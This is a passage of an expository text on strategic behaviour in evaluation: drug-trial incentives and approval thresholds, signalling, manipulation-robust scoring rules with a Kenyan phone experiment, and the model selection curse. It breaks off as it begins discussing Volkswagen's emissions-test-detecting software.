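The benefit can disappear if the regulator does not know how many patients the sponsor could choose from. If she thinks one patient and ten patients are equally likely, the spread with normal deviations is 1.12, worse than with a random patient. If she wrongly believes that the sponsor chose at random, she overestimates the drug's effect by 1.54.

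Sponsors can also decide which patients get the drug and which join the comparison group, or run several trials and report the best. Di Tillio and colleagues compare these practices in a model where every quantity has two possible values. A regulator who is hard to convince loses from biased enrolment and biased reporting, but gains from biased assignment if she anticipates it. This can help her because the sponsor uses its knowledge of the patients to separate the two groups, which can remove some noise from the comparison.

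### Two sites in a Montreal laboratory

Degan and colleagues tested a model of biased enrolment with two sites. A treatment is equally likely to work or fail at each site, independently of the other. If the evaluator approves it, she earns 50 points for each site where it works, minus a fixed sum. The researcher always wants approval. He privately learns whether the treatment works at one of the sites, then chooses a site for a public test.

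The sponsor's best strategy is to test the site he knows about if the treatment works there, and the other site if it doesn't. The test then succeeds three times in four instead of half the time. A success means the treatment is worth 67 points on average, compared with 75 if he had no private information. A failure means it is worth nothing, compared with 25, because he tests the other site only when he knows the treatment doesn't work at the first.

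| Cost of approval | Chance of approval, uninformed researcher | Chance of approval, informed researcher | Evaluator's gain, uninformed researcher | Evaluator's gain, informed researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 75% | 40 | 42.5 |
| 40 | 50% | 75% | 17.5 | 20 |
| 70 | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 0 |

In theory, the researcher's private knowledge helps the evaluator when the cost of approval is low, because it makes failures conclusive. When the cost is 70, that knowledge hurts them both. The evaluator no longer trusts a success enough to approve, so the researcher would be better off if he could prove that he had no private knowledge.

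In the experiment, 18 pairs of participants played 30 rounds with an uninformed researcher and then 30 with an informed one. Researchers followed the best strategy 84 per cent of the time, and a third of them always did. Evaluators followed the theory much less closely. The table gives their approval rates in the two situations where the researcher's private knowledge should have reversed their decision. Another 18 evaluators faced a computer that always followed the best strategy.

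| Situation | Researcher | Theory | Actual, human researchers | Actual, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test, cost 10 | Uninformed | 100% | 60% | 88% |
| Failed test, cost 10 | Informed | 0% | 43% | 37% |
| Successful test, cost 70 | Uninformed | 100% | 51% | 65% |
| Successful test, cost 70 | Informed | 0% | 46% | 46% |

Evaluators adjusted in the right direction, but by far too little. As a result, researchers gained from private knowledge at all three costs, even where in theory they should have lost.

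Evaluators lost little from some of these departures. At a cost of 70, the right choice was worth only about 5 points with an uninformed researcher and 3 with an informed one. At a cost of 10, approving after a failed test was even defensible against human researchers, who strayed from the best strategy often enough that a treatment with a failed test was worth about 12 points on average. Against the computer, such a treatment was worth nothing, yet evaluators still approved it 37 per cent of the time. This looks similar to the laboratory buyers' failure to reason about silence, since the evaluator has to consider why the researcher tested this site and not the other.

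### Whether to run the trial at all

Before a sponsor chooses patients, it has to decide whether a trial is worth paying for. Suppose the trial costs C, approval would bring a profit of R before that cost, and a useless drug passes with probability τ, the false-positive rate. A sponsor who knows that its drug is useless gains on average from running the trial if

τ × R > C.

The break-even rate is therefore C/R. If the trial costs $50 million, the rate is 10 per cent for a drug that would earn $500 million and 1 per cent for one that would earn $5 billion.

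Regulators control τ through the significance threshold. They approve a drug if its p-value, the probability that a useless drug would do at least as well in the trial, is below a limit such as 5 per cent. At that limit, a sponsor whose useless drug would earn $500 million if approved can expect only $25 million back from a $50 million trial, so it doesn't run one. If the drug would earn $5 billion, the sponsor can expect $250 million and runs the trial. The threshold therefore affects which drugs sponsors test as well as which ones regulators approve, and the same p-value is weaker evidence that a drug works when its market is large.

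Most sponsors are unsure whether their drug works, and the regulator does not know how unsure. Stephen Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, showed that the regulator can still limit the share of approved drugs that are useless. A sponsor who cares only about average profit runs a trial only if the drug's chance of passing is at least C/R. The chance that the drug is useless and passes is at most τ. Dividing τ by C/R gives the limit, so at most τR/C of the approved drugs are useless.

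Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, lower this ceiling to

τ × (R − C) ÷ [(1 − τ) × C].

The next table applies their formula to a trial that costs $50 million.

| False-positive rate | Most approvals that could be useless, $500 million drug | Most approvals that could be useless, $5 billion drug |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | no limit |
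| 1% | 9% | no limit |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% |

The true share is close to these ceilings only if sponsors are barely confident enough in their drugs to find a trial worthwhile.

Aleksey Tetenov, who introduced this approach in 2016, recommended a threshold of C/R. If sponsors know whether their drugs work, that threshold is the right safeguard against the worst case because it keeps useless drugs out, but it can fail badly if they don't know. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $500 million, so the threshold is 10 per cent. Suppose also that a working drug passes 80 per cent of the time and every sponsor thinks its drug has a 1 per cent chance of working. Each drug then has a 10.7 per cent chance of passing, so every sponsor expects revenue of $53.5 million and runs the trial, and 93 per cent of the drugs that pass are useless. Tetenov also defended C/R for unsure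 sponsors, as Shi and colleagues note, but he assumed that the regulator gains more from approving a drug the larger its effect.

### Evidence as a fair bet

Approval is an all-or-nothing reward, but the same reasoning extends to rewards that grow with the evidence. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) uses e-values to make this extension. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug is useless. It can be thought of as the payout on a one-dollar bet that the drug works, at odds that are fair or worse for the bettor if the drug is useless.

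Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment, and 70 per cent would recover with a drug that works. We start at 1 and multiply by 1.4 for each treated patient who recovers and by 0.6 for each who doesn't. If the drug is useless, each patient multiplies the total by 1 on average, so the result is an e-value. If eight patients in ten recover, the e-value is 1.4⁸ × 0.6², or about 5.3.

The regulator could let the sponsor earn its trial cost multiplied by the e-value, perhaps by capping sales. If a ten-patient trial cost $50 million, the sponsor of a useless drug would earn back $50 million on average, making no profit, while the sponsor of a working drug would earn about $221 million on average. If the drug is useless, an ordinary approval rule pays R/C per dollar of trial cost with probability τ. The average payout is at most 1 only when τ is no more than C/R. The rule's payout is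 therefore an e-value in exactly the cases where the rule is safe against sponsors who know their drugs are useless.

E-values also suit trials that stop early or run longer than planned. A sponsor can't raise the average e-value of a useless drug above 1 by choosing when to stop, just as a gambler can't beat a fair game by choosing when to leave. Running new trials until one passes an ordinary test raises the chance of a false positive, but in the participation model each trial costs the sponsor another C. At a 5 per cent threshold, each trial of the useless $500 million drug would lose money on average. Searching one trial's data for a favourable result costs much less. A sponsor who could test 20 unrelated outcomes and report the best would pass a useless drug 64 per cent of the time, so the regulator must still require sponsors to name their outcome in advance.

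### Sponsors who dislike risk

The break-even rate of C/R applies to a sponsor that cares only about its average profit. Many companies also avoid risk, which makes them more selective about the trials they run. Shi and colleagues extend the ceiling to risk-averse sponsors.

A common model of risk aversion measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, so that losing half of one's money is as bad as doubling it is good. Take a company with $100 million that is considering a $50 million trial for a drug worth $500 million. It will run the trial only if the chance of passing is at least 29 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if it did not mind risk. For a company with $5 billion, the threshold is only 10.4 per cent. The regulator can therefore infer more from a small company's decision to run an expensive trial than from a large company's.

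Shi and colleagues also calculate ceilings for three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval rules. They assume that a trial costs $200 million, that the company has $5 billion to spend, and that an approved drug that does not work earns $800 million in profit. The profit on a drug that works varies by column.

| Rule | False-positive rate | $1 billion, neutral to risk | $25 billion, neutral to risk | $25 billion, highly averse to risk |
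|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both with p below 0.05 | 0.0625% | 0.25% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| One trial with p below 0.01 | 0.5% | 2% | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| Two trials, either with p below 0.05 | 5% | 20% | 88.6% | 78.3% |

These percentages are upper limits on the share of approvals that could be useless, not estimates of the actual share. The share would reach 38.8 per cent only if every sponsor ran a $200 million trial of a drug it believed had less than a one in a hundred chance of working. The comparison between columns is more useful, and supports the researchers' suggestion that the FDA might accept weaker evidence for less lucrative drugs.

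### A critical threshold

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a sponsor that knows exactly how effective its drug is and chooses how many patients to enrol. The sponsor pays a fixed cost plus a sum for each patient. The regulator wants to avoid both approving drugs that are worse than the existing treatment and losing drugs that are better.

At the critical threshold, the sponsor of a drug exactly as good as the existing treatment breaks even. Such a drug passes with a probability equal to the threshold regardless of how many patients take part, so its sponsor would run the smallest trial allowed. The critical threshold is therefore the cost of that trial, including the fixed cost, divided by the revenue from approval.

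Below the critical threshold, only sponsors of better drugs take part. The regulator then makes no false approvals, and relaxing the threshold only means she loses fewer good drugs. Above it, relaxing the threshold still saves good drugs but also lets in some bad ones. She should therefore never set the threshold below the critical one, however she weighs the two kinds of error.

A regulator who looks only at the drugs submitted to her could miss this. As she relaxes the threshold, sponsors of slightly better drugs start running trials, and many of those drugs fail. The failure rate among good drugs in trials can therefore rise even though she loses fewer good drugs in total.

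Hossain and colleagues compared the model with public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. They report that at about the median revenue in each group, the critical threshold is close to the customary 5 per cent, and conclude that the model roughly captures the economics of drug approval. For heart drugs, the median fixed cost is $141 million, the median revenue is $3.56 billion, and each patient costs roughly $130,000. With these figures, the critical threshold would be 5 per cent if the smallest trial had 300 patients.

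This only weakly supports the model. Revenue from heart drugs ranges from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the same calculation gives 18 per cent at the low end and 1.8 per cent at the high end. The comparison also treats the FDA's rule as a single test at 5 per cent, but the agency typically asks for two successful trials, and a useless drug is far less likely to pass both.

A strict enough threshold prevents all false approvals only if sponsors know exactly how good their drugs are. Otherwise, a threshold that keeps out every company that is sure of failure can still admit many that are nearly sure, such as the sponsors with one chance in a hundred.

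### Good drugs that stay out

Strict thresholds can also deter sponsors from testing drugs that work. Suppose a drug for a rare disease would earn $300 million if approved and has a 20 per cent chance of working. A $50 million trial would detect a working drug 80 per cent of the time at a 5 per cent threshold. The sponsor expects $60 million in revenue, so it runs the trial. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 0.5 per cent, a trial of the same size detects a working drug only 46 per cent of the time. Expected revenue falls to $29 million, and the sponsor drops the drug without testing whether it works.

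Hossain and colleagues want the regulator to relax the threshold for such drugs. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, they put the critical threshold between 10 and 20 per cent. One objection is that a lenient threshold would also attract useless drugs with much larger markets. Hossain and colleagues reply that a useless drug would rarely earn so much, because doctors and later studies would expose it. That is reassuring only if they expose it quickly, since a sponsor only has to recover the cost of its trial. A regulator who can estimate the size of each drug's market could avoid the problem by setting different thresholds for different drugs.

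The regulator can't observe how much profit a sponsor expects or what it believes about the drug. To cap the share of approvals that are useless, she needs only an upper limit on the profit and doesn't have to know the sponsor's beliefs. But if she sets that limit too low, she will underestimate how large the share could be. If she thinks a drug could earn $500 million and the sponsor expects $5 billion, a threshold of 0.1 per cent allows up to 10 per cent of approvals to be useless, when she thought the maximum was 0.9 per cent.

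She also needs to know how much of a trial's cost the sponsor pays. If a charity or a tax credit covers half of a $50 million trial, the break-even rate for a $500 million drug falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The subsidy leads sponsors to test both promising drugs that were too expensive to test before and useless ones.

A harder problem is that the ceilings rely on sponsors judging their own chances correctly on average. A company that believes in a bad drug will pay for the trial as readily as a company with a good one. Its decision to pay therefore shows how confident it is, but the regulator would learn more from knowing how confident it should be.

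### Letting the sponsor choose its test

If sponsors do judge their drugs well, the regulator can get them to reveal more than a yes-or-no decision about a trial. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) proposes a menu of tests from which the sponsor picks one. Each test combines a significance threshold with a cost to the sponsor and a reward for passing.

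Suppose some sponsors think their drug has a 70 per cent chance of working and others think the chance is 20 per cent. Each drug would earn $700 million, and the trial still costs $50 million. The regulator offers a strict test with a 0.5 per cent threshold at no extra charge, and a lenient test with a 5 per cent threshold for a $100 million fee.

| Sponsor's chance that the drug works | Expected gain, strict test | Expected gain, lenient test | Useless share of approvals in the test it picks |
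|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $178 million | $253 million | 2.6% |
| 20% | $18 million | −$10 million | 4.1% |

Confident sponsors pay the fee for the lenient test because they expect to pass, and doubtful ones take the strict test. If the regulator gave everyone the lenient test without a fee, 20 per cent of the approved drugs from doubtful sponsors would be useless. If she gave everyone the strict test, confident sponsors' working drugs would pass 46 per cent of the time instead of 80. The menu avoids both problems, even though she can't tell the two kinds of sponsor apart beforehand. The fee works much like the audit in the first section, because only a sponsor with a good chance of success would find it worth paying.

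Shi and colleagues describe every menu that makes sponsors reveal their beliefs in this way. Let q be a sponsor's probability that its drug is useless, and let G(q) be the profit it expects from the item meant for it. When beliefs can take any value in a range, G must fall as q rises, curve upwards and never go below zero. Any curve with these properties yields such a menu. The curvature ensures that a sponsor who picks an item meant for someone else expects to earn less.

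The regulator can then give each sponsor the threshold she would have chosen had she known its beliefs. Shi and colleagues prove that the extra financial cost of doing this, compared with offering everyone the item meant for the most doubtful sponsor, can be as small as she likes. Confident sponsors must earn more than they could by posing as doubtful ones, but much of their extra gain comes from an easier test, which she wants them to have anyway.

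Such a menu requires powers that a drug regulator may not have. In the general result, she sets the threshold, the cost and the reward for each item, but the reward for an approved drug depends mostly on what patients and insurers will pay. If the reward is the same for every item, she can still vary the fee, but only one menu separates a continuous range of sponsors, and the statistics of the trial limit which beliefs it can reveal. The model also assumes that sponsors are risk-neutral. In the example, a small company with a promising drug might choose the strict test because it could not afford to lose the $100 million fee, and the regulator would wrongly infer that the company doubted its drug.

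## An applicant who knows how the score is computed

In the last section, confident drug sponsors set themselves apart by paying a fee that less confident ones thought too high. Michael Spence's 1973 model of education works similarly. Suppose half of all workers are able. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer over his career and any other worker is worth 1, but employers can see only how long each one studied. A year of study costs an able worker 0.5 and costs the others 1, because they find it harder.

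If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of study, an able worker who studies that long nets 1.25. A less able worker would net only 0.5, so he takes a job that pays 1 instead. Study is therefore a costly signal that separates the two groups, and it would also separate them under any requirement between one and two years. Workers learn nothing useful by studying in this model, and study can leave both groups worse off, because employers would pay every worker the average of 1.5 if study were impossible.

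Like the audit in the first section, study is informative only because it is less of a burden for better candidates. Many scores lack this property. For example, a borrower's skill at improving his credit score may have little to do with whether he will repay.

### Quality mixed with gaming skill

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe each applicant by two numbers. His natural action η is what the scorer would observe if nothing depended on it, and it is also what she wants to know. His gaming ability γ measures how cheaply he can raise the figure she sees. She observes x and makes a decision Y = βx + β₀, where β is the weight she gives the data. The applicant wants a high decision, but moving x away from η costs him (x − η)² ÷ 2mγ, where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate in general. His best choice is

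x = η + mβγ.

The scorer sees only the sum, so she cannot tell a good applicant from one who is skilled at gaming the score. Suppose η and γ are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation.

| Manipulability times weight (mβ) | Correlation of the score with quality | Correlation of the score with gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

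The more a decision depends on the score, the less informative the score is about quality. *Muddled Information*, an earlier paper by Frankel and Kartik, explores this effect, which comes from differences in applicants' gaming ability. If every applicant had the same γ, all scores would rise by the same amount and the scorer could subtract it, though the applicants would still have wasted their effort.

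Gaming can even help the scorer if it is easier for the people she is looking for, as studying is in Spence's model. She may also value the skill itself, as a college might want students who are good at preparing for tests because they will take more tests there.

### A cut-off that everyone can see

In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters studied a problem they called strategic classification. A scorer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, who can then spend money or effort to change their features.

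Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, raising the score costs 2 per point, and only people with a true score of at least 6 are qualified. An applicant will raise their score by at most half a point. If the scorer announces a cut-off of 6, everyone with a true score above 5.5 gets in. If she announces 6.5, reaching it would cost unqualified applicants more than acceptance is worth, so she accepts exactly the qualified ones. She therefore gains by announcing a stricter standard than the one she believes in, as the drug regulator did.

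The burden falls on qualified applicants with true scores between 6 and 6.5. Someone at 6.4 has to spend 0.2 to get in, and someone at 6.1 has to spend 0.8. With a cut-off of 6, they would have spent nothing. The next table assumes that true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Who pays to raise their score | Average payment | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at 6 | Unqualified, 5.5 to 6 | 0.5 | 5% of applicants |
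| Accept at 6.5 | Qualified, 6 to 6.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Lottery between 5.75 and 6.25 | Nobody | 0 | 1.25% of applicants |

The stricter cut-off does not reduce the total spent on gaming. Unqualified applicants no longer game the score to get places they should not have, but qualified applicants now have to game it to get places they deserve.

Under the lottery in the last row, the chance of acceptance rises steadily from 0 at a score of 5.75 to 1 at 6.25. Within that range, raising his score by a tenth of a point adds 20 percentage points to an applicant's chance and costs him 0.2, so he gains nothing by gaming. Braverman and Garg argued in 2019 that such randomness can improve accuracy and save applicants money. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, object that a random rule defeats one purpose of transparency, to let people know how they are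 judged. That objection seems weak when the scorer publishes the odds, though a qualified applicant who loses the draw may disagree.

No single cut-off works when applicants have different costs. Suppose the scorer wants to accept applicants whose true score is at least 6, and raising the score costs rich applicants 1 per point and poor ones 4. A cut-off of 6.5 admits rich applicants with true scores from 5.5 and rejects poor ones below 6.25, so her mistakes in both directions favour the rich. Among the qualified applicants she accepts, a poor one at 6.3 pays 0.8 to reach the cut-off and a rich one at 6.3 pays 0.2. Separate cut-offs of 7 for the rich and 6.25 for the poor would correct her decisions, but she would need to know who was rich, and the law may forbid her to treat the groups differently.

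All of this assumes that applicants raise their scores without becoming more qualified. If the extra half-point comes from learning the material, an applicant who starts at 5.5 and reaches 6 is now qualified, and the honest cut-off is right. Posting a cut-off of 6.5 would discourage everyone between 5.5 and 6 from making that effort. A scorer therefore has to know whether applicants are gaming or improving before she raises the cut-off.

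### How much weight a manipulable score deserves

In the linear model, the scorer chooses a weight instead of a cut-off. Let η and γ be uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1, let m be 1, and measure both from their averages, since β₀ can absorb any average inflation. Applicants choose x = η + βγ, so her error is

βx − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η,

and her average squared error is

L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

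The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming.

Before anyone games the score, a regression of quality on the score has a slope of 1. A scorer who conditions naively uses that weight, and her average squared error is 1, exactly what it would be if she ignored the data and treated everyone as average. Suppose she then gathers new data and runs the regression again. The slope is now

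covariance ÷ variance = 1 ÷ (1 + β²),

or 0.5. If she keeps refitting, her weight goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. At that fixed point, the weight she uses is also the best-fitting one for the data it produces.

She can still do better by changing the weight β. Setting the derivative of L(β) to zero gives 2β³ + β = 1, so the best weight is 0.59. The table splits her error into the part that would remain even if she made the best possible use of the data and the part added by falling short of that.

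| Weight she uses | Best-fitting weight afterwards | Loss from poor data | Loss from misusing the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At the fixed point she already makes the best use of her data, so lowering the weight slightly adds very little to her loss from misusing them. It also reduces gaming, and the gain from better data is larger than the added loss. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.63 adds 0.01 to the loss from misuse and takes 0.03 off the loss from poor data. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best linear rule gives the data less weight than any fixed point with a positive weight, whatever the correlation between quality and gaming ability. When the two are uncorrelated, the best weight is between 79 and 100 per cent of the fixed-point weight, and the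 reduction is larger when the data are easier to manipulate.

The best weight can exceed the naive weight of 1 if low-quality applicants are the most willing to game the score. Sellers of shoddy goods, for example, may be the most willing to buy fake reviews. If gaming is mild, it mainly narrows the gap between good and bad sellers' ratings, and the scorer should use a weight above 1 to widen it again.

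Keeping to the lower weight requires commitment. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, any analyst who reruns the regression will tell the scorer to use 0.74. If she follows that advice and applicants expect her to, she ends up back at 0.68. Competition makes commitment harder, because a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would make worse loans than rivals that used them fully. Frankel and Kartik suggest that the fixed point may describe a competitive market, and that a government could improve on it.

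Ian Ball's work on scoring offers another solution. An intermediary such as a credit bureau combines several features into one score. A lender who sees only the score can rescale it, but she can't restore the weight of a feature the bureau has deliberately underweighted.

### Why refitting may not be enough

Many firms keep their rules secret and refit them from time to time. In the example above, refitting led to a stable weight, as it did for the market maker who kept re-estimating the effect of orders on prices. But if the data are three times as manipulable, a scorer who starts from a weight of 1 and uses only the latest data ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. She never reaches the fixed point of 0.40, which is itself higher than the best weight, one third.

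Björkegren and colleagues simulated a harder case with three features, which they chose to show how standard methods can fail. The most predictive feature was also the easiest to manipulate. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 before applicants responded and 3,961 afterwards. The error fell to 626 after one refit and 8.4 after two, but reached 1.96 only after about a thousand refits on all the accumulated data. A rule that allowed for manipulation from the start had an error of 1.94.

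Their method minimises the error that will remain after people respond. If C is a matrix of the costs of changing each behaviour, a person facing weights β moves from his natural behaviour by C⁻¹β. The rule therefore chooses the weights that minimise the average of

[y − β₀ − β′(natural behaviour + C⁻¹β)]²,

where y is the decision the scorer would ideally make. This moves weight towards behaviour that is costly to change. Ordinary methods for simplifying a regression can do the reverse. In one of the simulations, a popular one called LASSO dropped the feature that was harder to manipulate, because it was less predictive in the original data.

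The method depends on estimates of C. When the researchers doubled the costs and ignored the links between features, the error rose from 1.94 to 10.8, which was still far lower than the ordinary regression's error.

### Paying Kenyans to use their phones differently

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method with 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya already set credit limits by analysing how applicants use their phones, and about 27 per cent of adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid small rewards each week.

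They first measured how people used their phones in weeks without incentives. Then they offered randomly chosen rewards for single actions, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. An extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, but an extra cent per weekend call to someone outside their contacts produced only about one more call. People changed texts more easily than calls, and outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

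In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The next table shows the two rules for income. The last two columns apply the estimated costs to a typical participant who knows the rule.

| Weekly behaviour | Ordinary rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action | Expected change, ordinary | Expected change, robust |
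|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | −11.3 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 | +1.7 | 0 |
| Texts, 6pm to 10pm | 0 | −0.121 | 0 | −2.1 |

Some participants saw the formula and could try out different behaviour with on-screen sliders. They made about 12 more calls a week than people without incentives and sent about 16 fewer texts, both of which the rules rewarded. But the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish either change from zero.

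The researchers then measured the typical payment error by comparing what the app paid people with what it would have paid based on the truth about them.

| Target | Formula | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Secret | $3.24 | $3.23 |
| Income | Disclosed | $3.87 | $3.66 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity | Secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity | Disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

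Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent. With the formula disclosed, the robust rule's error was 13 per cent smaller than the ordinary rule's across the three targets. Switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one raised the error by only 8 per cent, which the researchers treat as an upper limit on the error that transparency adds.

These results favour the robust rule, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The tests of the disclosed income rules covered only 91 and 74 person-weeks. Phone use also predicted little to begin with, since simple three-variable rules explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in income and less than 1 per cent in intelligence scores.

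The payments for gaming were small too. The average changes in behaviour would have altered a person's payment by about 13 cents at the ordinary rule's rates. If everyone had shifted by that amount, the typical error could not have risen by the 63 cents observed for income. Either a few participants changed their behaviour a lot, or much of the increase was due to chance.

### Suppliers who tell the truth less precisely

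Gaming a score requires a stake in how it comes out, but people who supply data can degrade an estimate even when they want it to be accurate and never lie. *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates with Strategic Data Sources* (Roussillon, Gast and colleagues, 2022) considers people who each choose how precise a figure to report. Precision requires effort or a loss of privacy, and everyone benefits equally from a good estimate. Patients might contribute medical data this way, since all of them gain from better knowledge of a disease.

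A simple case is estimating an average. Let each supplier's precision be 1 divided by the variance of his report. The variance of the combined estimate is then 1 divided by the total precision. Suppose each supplier minimises his own cost plus this variance, and each unit of precision costs 0.01. When total precision is 10, a slight increase by one supplier would reduce the variance at a rate of 1/10², or 0.01 per unit, which equals his cost per unit. Total precision therefore stays at 10 however many people take part, and new suppliers only allow the others to provide less.

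If the cost rises with the square of precision, the estimate improves as more people join, but slowly. All three columns in the table start with ten suppliers who each provide one unit.

| Suppliers | Variance if precision is fixed | Variance if cost is 0.005 × precision² | Variance if cost is 0.01 × precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.1 |
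| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Roussillon and colleagues prove the corresponding results for regressions with several variables. In ordinary statistical theory, the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. When the cost of precision rises faster than precision, the variance falls more slowly than 1/n. When the cost is proportional to precision, the variance does not approach zero as n grows.

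The reports in this model are unbiased, and the analyst knows how precise each one is, so she does not misread them. She goes wrong only if she expects each of ten thousand volunteers to take as much care as each of ten did. The model leaves out payment and habit, which may keep real suppliers more careful than it predicts.

### Honest reports to a well-meaning statistician

*The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) shows that honesty can be a mistake even when the receiver wants only what is best for the source, if the receiver uses a statistical procedure that decides which facts matter.

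Suppose the right dose of a medicine is 12 for patients with a certain risk factor and 10 for everyone else. A program estimates these doses from one past observation per group. Each observation is 1 too low with probability 0.8 and 4 too high with probability 0.2, so the errors average zero. To limit the effect of noise, the program uses the risk factor only if the two observations differ by at least 5. Otherwise it gives everyone the average of the two.

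The observations differ by that much only when the one for patients with the risk factor is 16 and the other is 9. In that case, a patient with the risk factor who admits it gets a dose of 16, which is 4 too high. If he denies it, he gets 9, which is only 3 too low. In every other case, his answer makes no difference. He should therefore lie, even though he and the program want the same thing.

The program uses his answer only when chance has exaggerated the effect of the risk factor, so a false answer partly corrects the error. Eliaz and Spiegler compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. If the program always used the risk factor, an honest answer would be best, with an average squared error of 4 compared with 8 for a false answer.

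The example also depends on lopsided errors. Eliaz and Spiegler find that honesty is always best when errors are equally likely to fall on either side. With lopsided errors, the incentive to misreport can persist even in large samples. Few patients could work this out, but a website's user might discover that deleting a cookie, which hides part of his browsing history, brings him better recommendations.

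### Applicants who do not know the rule

One objection to these models is that applicants seldom know how a scorer computes their score. The Kenyan experiment supports this objection. Participants who were told only to use their phones like a high earner made about 7 fewer calls and sent about 14 more texts a week. Both changes were in the wrong direction, though again the estimates are too noisy to rule out no change. Even the participants who saw the formula needed help. Focus groups had trouble with decimals, so the researchers rewrote a reward of 0.3 shillings per text as 3 shillings for every 10 texts.

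But people can respond to a rule without knowing it exactly. According to Björkegren and colleagues, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census in Indonesia led people to report 16 per cent fewer of them in a later survey. Rules can also leak, as in Colombia, where manipulation reached an amount equal to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned how the government decided who qualified for a welfare programme.

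The scorer can do worse when only some applicants know the rule than when all or none of them do. Suppose half the applicants in the earlier cut-off example know it. With a cut-off of 6, she wrongly accepts informed applicants between 5.5 and 6, and with a cut-off of 6.5 she wrongly rejects uninformed ones between 6 and 6.5. At either cut-off, or any in between, she makes the wrong decision on 2.5 per cent of applicants. She could avoid mistakes entirely with a cut-off of 6 if nobody knew the rule, or 6.5 if everybody did. Knowing the rule is a form of gaming ability, and her mistakes arise because that ability varies among applicants.

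This argument for publishing the rule assumes that all informed applicants have the same costs. The Kenyan participants' costs differed, and both rules performed worse when the researchers disclosed them.

Applicants may also be wrong about how the scorer thinks. Anand and Akyol (2024), in *On the Impact of Bounded Rationality in Strategic Data Gathering*, model a survey about a new plastic product, in which some people slant their answers because of their views on climate change. The analyst knows what kinds of respondents there are and corrects for them. In the numerical examples, she does best when respondents are honest, and she does worse when everyone slants their answers believing she will take them at face value than when they all understand that she will correct for it. The examples use no data from real surveys.

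A scorer may not know the costs of manipulation either, and few can run an experiment on 1,557 people to find out. Whether applicants know their own costs matters less, because the scorer only needs to predict how their behaviour will change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their predictions implied costs that were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the experimental estimates.

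*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the latest version of the study, also estimates costs from hypothetical survey questions. By the survey estimates, a call is only about 1.4 times as costly to change as a text, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. Even so, the researchers' model predicts that a disclosed income rule based on the survey would achieve about four fifths of the improvement from using the experimental costs, though it predicts no improvement for intelligence.

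A scorer who keeps her rule secret can also make it robust in case it leaks. In Kenya, the robust rule's errors were on average no larger than the ordinary rule's while both were secret.

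## A machine that behaves differently when tested

The applicants in the last section changed their behaviour to suit a scoring rule. A machine can do this too if it can detect the test. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. That figure comes from a US Department of Justice statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it agreed to plead guilty in 2017. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the number at about 590,000 in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

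### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

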